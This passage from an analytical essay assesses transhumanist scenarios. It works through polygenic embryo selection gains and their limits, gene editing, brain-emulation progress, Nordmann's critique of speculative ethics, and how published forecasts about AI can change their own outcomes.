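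One couple who invested in Origin and gave it embryos show why some parents want editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. Each of her embryos has about an even chance of inheriting it, so a couple with five embryos would have a 97 percent chance of at least one without it. Most such couples can therefore rely on testing and don't need editing. The Ezras got only one healthy embryo from several rounds of IVF, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

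Some gene-editing scientists distrust the companies. Fyodor Urnov, who is planning a custom treatment for another sick child, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Truthdig reported open interest in engineering smarter and stronger children at a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley, attended by about 100 people, including investors and company founders. This partly supports Urnov's suspicion but doesn't establish what any one company intends.

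According to Hunt, the law in 70 countries treats editing embryos for reproduction as too dangerous. In the United States, Congress bars the FDA from considering a trial, and Tie hopes to gather enough data to change that. Many scientists called for a moratorium after the 2018 births, and in May 2025 three international gene-therapy organisations called for one lasting ten years. Niakan, Egli and Origin can still study donated embryos, usually for up to 14 days, but none may start a pregnancy. The bioethicist Alta Charo expects some clinics to move to countries with looser rules.

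### Choosing among unedited embryos

Embryo selection faces fewer legal barriers, and children have been born after it. A clinic tests the DNA of several embryos and gives each a polygenic score, which is the sum of the estimated effects of many variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people. A typical variant changes height by about a millimetre, but a score built from 12,000 places in the genome has a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (2024) notes that patients in some countries can already buy such screening.

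The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is approximately:

Gain = E(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, and R² is the share of its variation in the population that the score explains. The score's standard deviation is σ × √R². A couple's embryos differ less than unrelated people do because they have the same parents. Only about half of the variation in the score occurs within a family, so the formula divides R² by two. E(n) is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the highest of n random draws from a bell curve and the average, and it is 1.54 for ten embryos.

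If the trait is IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, and the score explains 5 percent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. If the score explains 10 percent, the gain is about 5.2 points.

| Number of embryos | E(n) | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.10 | Gain if R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
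| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

The gain from embryo selection grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. Selecting from 1,000 embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

Published estimates are similar to those in the lower R² rows. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that screening with the scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points. Companies have promised more. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics was telling prospective clients that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six points. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that explains at least 13.5 percent of the variation among unrelated people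 and works just as well among siblings.

Scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. Parents who have variants associated with education may also own more books and live near better schools, so the effects estimated by comparing unrelated people include part of the effect of that upbringing. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help to choose between them. If the variants' real effects are half of those estimates, the gain of 3.7 points falls to about 1.8.

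Scores also transfer poorly between populations. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that they predict best in people who resemble those in the original research, most of whom had European ancestry. Many of the variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited with the true cause, and that link may not hold in another population. If R² falls to a quarter of its original value, the gain halves.

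Even the full gain is only an average, and the IQ scores of siblings typically differ by more than 10 points. With a gain of 3.7 points, the child from the chosen embryo would outscore a child from a randomly chosen embryo of the same couple only about 60 percent of the time. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, so the parents would have to use one with a lower score. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) warns that most of the evidence for polygenic screening comes from models rather than children.

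The benefit of selecting embryos against disease can look large or negligible, depending on whether it is reported as a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. Suppose a couple choose the lowest-risk of five embryos, using a score that explains 7 percent of the variation in liability to schizophrenia. The risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. A company could truthfully advertise that the test halves the risk, but about 200 couples would have to use it to prevent one case. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, showed that the halving depends on choosing the embryo with the lowest score. Parents who only reject embryos with very high scores gain almost nothing. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, concluded from this work that screening has few benefits.

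### Whether selection could run away

A single round of selection is much too weak to produce a superintelligence, but each generation could repeat it. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos, the score always explained 10 percent of the variation, and each generation took 25 years, average IQ would rise by about 21 points in a century. Average IQ scores in many countries rose faster than that during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade, without genetic selection.

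The gains would also be hard to sustain. A selected person who had children with an unselected one would pass on only half the gain. If 1 percent of couples took part, the population's average would rise by a twentieth of a point per generation. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on, so later rounds would add less.

More intelligent people might invent better scores for selecting embryos, creating the kind of feedback loop Good described. But each generation would still need 20 to 30 years to grow up and have children, and a minimum generation time that long rules out a finite-time singularity under Ord's theorem. AI developers can complete many rounds of improvement before one selected child finishes school.

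In 2014 the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a way to avoid most of the wait. Scientists would take stem cells from the best-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. A round might take six months or less, because nobody would have to be born between rounds. They calculated that if the score captured half of the variation in IQ, one round with ten embryos would add 11.5 points. For ten rounds they set an upper limit of 130 points, and they expected diminishing returns to reduce the total.

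Ten rounds of selection, using a score that explains 10 percent of the variation, would add at most 52 IQ points, and probably far fewer. Each round reshuffles the DNA, which gradually weakens the link between the markers and the causes they stood for and makes the score less accurate. Nobody could check the predictions between rounds, because an embryo's IQ can't be measured. By the later rounds, scientists would be applying the score to combinations of genes that no living person has.

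The laboratory technique is also incomplete. Japanese scientists produced healthy mice in 2016 from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In 2024 a team at Kyoto University grew large numbers of early precursors of human eggs and sperm, which could not yet produce an embryo. In 2025 researchers in Oregon used a different method to make 82 human eggs from the nuclei of skin cells. About 9 percent of them developed for six days after fertilisation, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

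Even if the technique worked, the rounds in the laboratory would not form an intelligence explosion, because scientists would apply the same score each time and the embryos would not design their successors. Any contribution from the children would come about two decades later. Shulman and Bostrom's method might produce one large jump in human ability, but each further round of feedback would take another generation.

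The table separates the steps that people have carried out from the ones each proposal still needs.

| Proposal | Steps already demonstrated | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing one mutation in the liver | Custom treatment of an infant | Success in many patients over many years |
| Repairing one mutation in an embryo | Base editing in laboratory embryos | The same edit in every cell, without errors elsewhere |
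| Editing dozens of variants in an embryo | None beyond mathematical models and limited multiple editing in cells | Known causes, accurate editing on that scale and evidence of safety |
| Choosing the embryo with the best score | Births after screening | Evidence that the children differ as predicted |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Mice from laboratory-grown eggs | Normal human eggs and sperm, and scores that stay accurate |

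AI may help with some of the missing steps. Origin already tests gene editors designed with AI's help, and better analysis of genetic data could identify more of the variants that cause a trait. But AI can't easily replace the final test. As Zoloth points out, nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without a pregnancy and a child, and the effects on that child's intelligence, health and eventual children would take decades to appear.

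## Whether transhumanist scenarios count as anticipation or speculation

The effects of embryo selection, or of a brain implant in a healthy person, would take decades to appear, and people will have to make many decisions before then. Supporters tend to call reasoning about such futures anticipation, while critics call it speculation. They sometimes misunderstand each other because "anticipation" has several meanings.

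Anticipation can mean forecasting an event, as Kurzweil does when he puts the singularity in 2045. It can also mean preparing for something that may never happen, as people do when they insure a house against fire. In French, *anticipation* is also a name for fiction set in the future, and the publisher Fleuve Noir gave that title to a science-fiction series it began in 1951. Fiction needs only a coherent story, while insurance makes sense only if there is a real chance of fire, and a forecast needs evidence of how likely the event is and when it will come.

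A scenario can therefore be a poor forecast and still be worth preparing for. Anticipation can usefully be defined as preparing for a future that present evidence makes a real possibility, and speculation as reasoning about a future that lacks such support.

### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann, a philosopher of science, criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for arguing from an "if" about a merely possible technology to a consequence that seems to demand attention now. Readers then worry about the consequence as though the technology were on its way.

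Ageing is one of Nordmann's examples. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann thinks this easily turns into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in people's deaths, which takes for granted that the research is likely to succeed. He contrasts it with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People responded to that warning by asking whether the trend was real and how to stop it, rather than by debating the ethics of underwater life.

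Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is scarce, so imaginary problems take attention from real ones. He would rather ethicists study deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already alter patients' movements and moods. Ashouri and colleagues describe a similar danger among developers, who tend to put off ethical questions about new technology as problems for a hypothetical future.

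His most ambitious objection is that people can't coherently imagine being a different kind of creature and can only imagine having more of one trait at a time. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) similarly argue in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* that some enhancements might change a person's values so deeply that nobody could know beforehand whether that person would welcome the result. But the same is true of becoming a parent, as the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued, and people still discuss and plan for it. The difficulty is about whether a person can make a fully informed choice, and it doesn't make the technology any less likely.

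Nordmann has a stronger case when he attacks a particular extrapolation. In 2002, patients using brain-computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts.

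The forecast failed, since even the speech implant that averages 56 words a minute is much slower than conversation. But that is more than fifty times the 2006 rate, and the implant achieves it by decoding attempted mouth movements, not thoughts. Nordmann was right about mind-reading, but anyone who dismissed fast communication for that reason would have been wrong.

### Why unlikely futures can deserve study

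The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a scenario's severity matters as well as its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of a thousand lives, so a severe enough harm can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance. She thought ethicists should ask what work would do the most good, and that debating whether a topic is speculative distracts from that question.

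Roache's argument works best when somebody can estimate the probability. If an event would kill a million people and its chance might be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the expected toll ranges from a thousand deaths to a thousandth of one. Anyone can also make an unlikely story look important by raising the stakes. Her reply gives a good reason not to dismiss a scenario merely because it is improbable, but little help in choosing among the many improbable scenarios people can invent.

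Human-level AI, one of Nordmann's own examples, now counts against his argument. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without such AI rested on a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann answered that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. Twenty years after Bostrom wrote, several well-known forecasters expect human-level AI by about 2030, and ethicists who had ignored the subject would have lost most of the time available to study it. However, molecular manufacturing, the construction of goods atom by atom, also attracted ethicists in 2007 and still does not exist.

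Other writers try to settle the matter by looking at the purpose of the speculation. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts extreme examples as tests of moral theories meant to hold even in extreme circumstances. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent problems. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more features of a technology writers have to invent, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical advice. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn, however, that judging all bioethics by its practical impact could crowd out useful speculative work.

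The sliding scale gives sensible results for these cases. Regulators can already write rules about what companies may promise from embryo screening, because the accuracy of the scores and the usual number of embryos are known. Nobody could write comparable rules for uploaded minds without first guessing whether uploading kills the original person and how many copies it can make.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, is sympathetic to radical enhancement, meaning abilities far beyond any human's, but he notes that people are much better at contemplating it than achieving it. It would also change the values people later used to judge it. He sees this as some reason to proceed in small steps. Each step also produces evidence about the next.

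### What a vision does before it comes true

Nordmann recommends a middle course called vision assessment, which studies the effects a vision has now without predicting whether it will come true. He cites the work of Armin Grunwald, a specialist in technology assessment. For the claim that people will merge with AI, an assessor would ask how credible it is, what problem the merger is supposed to solve, and which research the claim helps to fund. Grunwald accepts speculation if writers make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

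The political scientist David Guston proposes a more practical version called anticipatory governance. It combines the study of several possible futures with public discussion and with social research inside laboratories, so that society can steer a technology while that is still possible. He compares anticipation to physical exercise, which prepares a person for challenges without predicting them.

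Transhumanist visions can have effects long before the technology works. Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists, engineers and scientists for *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, and argues that such visions influence research priorities and funding. Interviews are good evidence that people take a vision seriously, but weaker evidence of what funders would have done without it.

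Nordmann thinks critics should concentrate on visions that explicitly support current research. By that standard, uploading deserves scrutiny in 2026, because the company Eon Systems is working towards a simulated human brain. But a government with a limited budget also has to decide whether to prepare first for gene-edited children or for uploaded minds. To do that, it has to judge how likely each one is, a judgement that practitioners of vision assessment try to avoid.

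Some critics deny that the singularity is a fit subject for debate. Eden reports that opponents have mocked it as the "Rapture of the Nerds", and that an American think tank called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He replies that such critics often attack the plots of films. Most of the scholars he surveyed worry about powerful machines that are indifferent to human interests, and reject the idea of robots that turn on people out of malice.

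Eden is right that mocking a film does not refute a hypothesis. His evidence that experts agree is weaker. He notes that nobody in the conference sessions he organised on the singularity argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but people who consider the subject worthless had little reason to attend. A debate can also be legitimate even if the event is unlikely.

### How close brain emulation is

Mind uploading is particularly hard to judge because some of the necessary research is advancing quickly while other parts have barely begun. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces what a brain does by any method, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but it would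 probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that combines them. They make the map by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing them and tracing every nerve fibre from slice to slice. They have done this for a worm with 302 neurons and for adult fruit flies. The latest fly map covers a male's brain and nerve cord and contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

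The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, for the original worm map published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion. The cost halved about once every five years between 1986 and 2025, but it would have to halve every nine months to reach $1 by 2030.

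Progress that fast has happened once, when software took over most of the tracing in fly brains and the human work per neuron fell from 11.2 hours in 2018 to 19 minutes in 2021. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons now thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. A 2023 estimate for human checking alone was $7 billion to $21 billion.

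Recording neural activity is much harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and even in the worm the figure is about half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then use that knowledge to fill the gaps in recordings from larger ones.

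The best-known fly brain model, built by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, shows how much a map of neural connections alone can predict. It simulates about 127,400 neurons, each of which fires when its summed inputs pass a threshold. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains that only the layout and the number of contacts come from the map. Software predicted whether each contact excites or inhibits, and every neuron has the same electrical properties. The researchers adjusted a single number, the strength of a contact, until a simulated taste of sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model then got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right.

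That is impressive for such a simple model, but the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming. The model can't learn, and its neurons fire only when stimulated. In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a version of it to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons estimates that just mapping the mouse brain would take more than twice as long.

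After the male fly map came out, hobbyists published videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could check did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one piece of music and hardly used its simulated eyes.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to an impressive demonstration of brain simulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. But they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so the simulation resembled a human brain only in size.

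The greatest uncertainty is which biological details an emulation needs. Hormones, cells other than neurons and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits may all matter. Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still have no complete emulation of its 302 neurons, which suggests that a wiring map may not be enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that emulation is three to eight years away for flies and young zebrafish, and probably a few decades away for humans. Even a faithful human emulation would leave open whether the original person had survived, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues set aside.

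### Four tests of a scenario

Nordmann distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what people can build, and objects when writers treat the two as the same. His comparison with global warming adds that a sound extrapolation relies on a real trend and needs no unknown breakthrough. Together with Roache's demand that people weigh the stakes as well, this suggests four questions to ask before preparing for a scenario:

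1. Has anyone shown the mechanism working?
2. Are the missing steps known?
3. Is the quantity that matters improving?
4. Does a known barrier stand in the way?

| Scenario | Mechanism shown? | Missing steps known? | Relevant quantity improving? | Known barrier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored sight | Yes, in patients | Largely: finer pixels and a wider view | Yes: 60 electrodes in an earlier implant, 378 pixels now | It needs surviving nerve cells | Anticipation |
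| Better-than-normal sight from an implant | No | Partly | Yes, but still far below normal | The implant would displace healthy cells | Speculation |
| Selection for intelligence | Partly: scores predict small differences, but nobody has measured a gain in selected children | Yes for a few points; no for large gains | Yes, slowly | Few embryos and long generations | Anticipation of small gains; speculation about superintelligence |
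| Mind uploading | No; only partial models of small animals | No: nobody knows which details matter | Mapping, yes; recording in people, very little | Severe limits on recording whole mammalian brains | Speculation |
| AI-driven acceleration | Yes, with people directing the research | Partly: choosing good experiments is one | Yes: the length of task AI can do doubles in four to seven months | Computing power and harder problems may slow it | Anticipation of faster progress; speculation about a runaway explosion |

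Some answers matter more than others, so they can't simply be added up into a score. A mechanism nobody has demonstrated matters more than a slow trend, because a trend can't lead to something that may not work at all. The result also depends on how ambitious the scenario is. Screening embryos for two or three extra IQ points uses the same technique as breeding a superintelligence, but only the smaller gain is close to what the evidence supports.

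Better-than-normal sight is speculative only if it comes from an implant. Telescopes and night-vision goggles already let people see what unaided eyes can't, and people can put them aside after use. Nordmann calls such gains enhancement effects, and he thinks they deserve ethical attention because they exist.

Applying these tests in 2007 would have led to a serious mistake. Computing power was improving and no known barrier ruled out human-level AI, but nobody had shown a machine with broad abilities or knew what steps were missing. The tests would have classed human-level AI as speculation, less than twenty years before governments had to deal with its early forms. Preparations for a scenario classed as speculation should therefore be kept cheap, and the scenario should be tested again later, especially when the stakes are high. For example, a few researchers can study the legal status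 of uploaded minds, but nobody needs to build a registry for them.

### Borrowed progress

Transhumanist scenarios often look better supported than they are because writers treat progress in one field as evidence of progress in another. Nordmann traces one version of this reasoning to Moore's law, which writers extend to technology in general. They then treat any small success in medicine as the start of a similar exponential curve. The workshop's forecast for brain-computer interfaces fits this pattern.

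The same mistake is easy to make with newer results. An implant that moves a cursor reveals little about copying a memory, and repairing one mutation in KJ Muldoon's liver reveals little about raising intelligence. A fly model that extends its feeding tube does not show that a mind can survive a transfer. These achievements are real, but they do not supply the steps missing from the other scenarios.

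AI helps with research in other fields, so its progress is the most tempting to cite as evidence for forecasts about them. For example, AI has made brain mapping far cheaper by tracing neurons, but it has not made it possible to record a living human brain cell by cell, and a faster tracing program won't change that. A useful check on whether progress in one field supports a forecast in another is whether anyone can name the obstacle it would remove.

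Success in one field can even make another less likely to be funded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulated brains are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, rapid progress in AI removes one commercial reason to build emulations, though medical researchers would still want them. Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines from one of enhanced people, and evidence that machines are approaching superintelligence doesn't show that people will be able to reach it too.

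### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about technology can affect the outcome because people react to it. Nordmann notes that Moore's law came true partly because the computer industry used it as a plan. Companies that expected chips to double in capacity on schedule invested enough to keep up. The later decades of Kurzweil's chart of computing therefore partly reflect the effects of people's belief in the trend.

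In 1993 Vinge listed competition among the causes of the singularity, because he thought the advantages of superhuman intelligence would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it first. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI can itself create this pressure. A company that considers the technology inevitable sees little point in holding back, since a rival would build it anyway. The West Point audience reasoned similarly when it told Chalmers that the American government would not prevent such AI.

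They distinguish this strong belief from a weaker one, which they attribute to Bostrom, that a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The weaker belief leaves more room for restraint because, on that view, people could still change the outcome.

Expecting a technological singularity can also make it less likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over while people do almost nothing about it. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. People might organise for or against AI before the machines arrive, and their conflict could speed up, divert or reverse AI development. The largest disruption could then come from the expectation of a technology that never appeared.

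Jedlička supports this with historical comparisons and theories of social behaviour, which show that it is possible but not how likely it is. The claim is also compatible with Fisher and Severini's argument, because the same forecast can make companies hurry and voters resist. Neither paper measures which reaction is stronger.

A simple model shows what this does to the idea of a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that an event will happen. People react, and the actual probability becomes f(p). The published forecast is correct only if:

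p = f(p)

Suppose an AI disaster has an 80 percent chance if nobody expects it, and every 10 points of published probability prompt enough precautions to cut that chance by 6 points. If p is the published probability, the actual chance is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If a forecaster publishes 80 percent and people believe it, their precautions cut the chance to 32 percent and make the forecast wrong. A forecast of 50 percent would be correct, because the precautions it prompts leave the chance at 50 percent.

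Sometimes each of several conflicting forecasts would come true if people believed it. In the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which Jedlička cites, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The bank would have survived if they had expected it to. A race to build AI could work the same way, in which case a forecaster who persuades people helps decide which future they get.

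It may also be impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose a government bans a line of research whenever the published chance of success reaches 50 percent. The chance is 80 percent without a ban and 10 percent with one. Any published figure below 50 percent is then too low, and any figure of 50 percent or more is too high. A forecast could be accurate only if the forecaster kept it private.

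For this reason, forecasts about AI are easier to judge when they include the reaction they assume, as Christiano's one-in-three estimate does. But forecasters have to state that assumption before the outcome is known, or anyone whose forecast failed could claim that the warning had worked. Von Foerster could have claimed this when families became smaller, but his population formula would have failed even if no one had read it.
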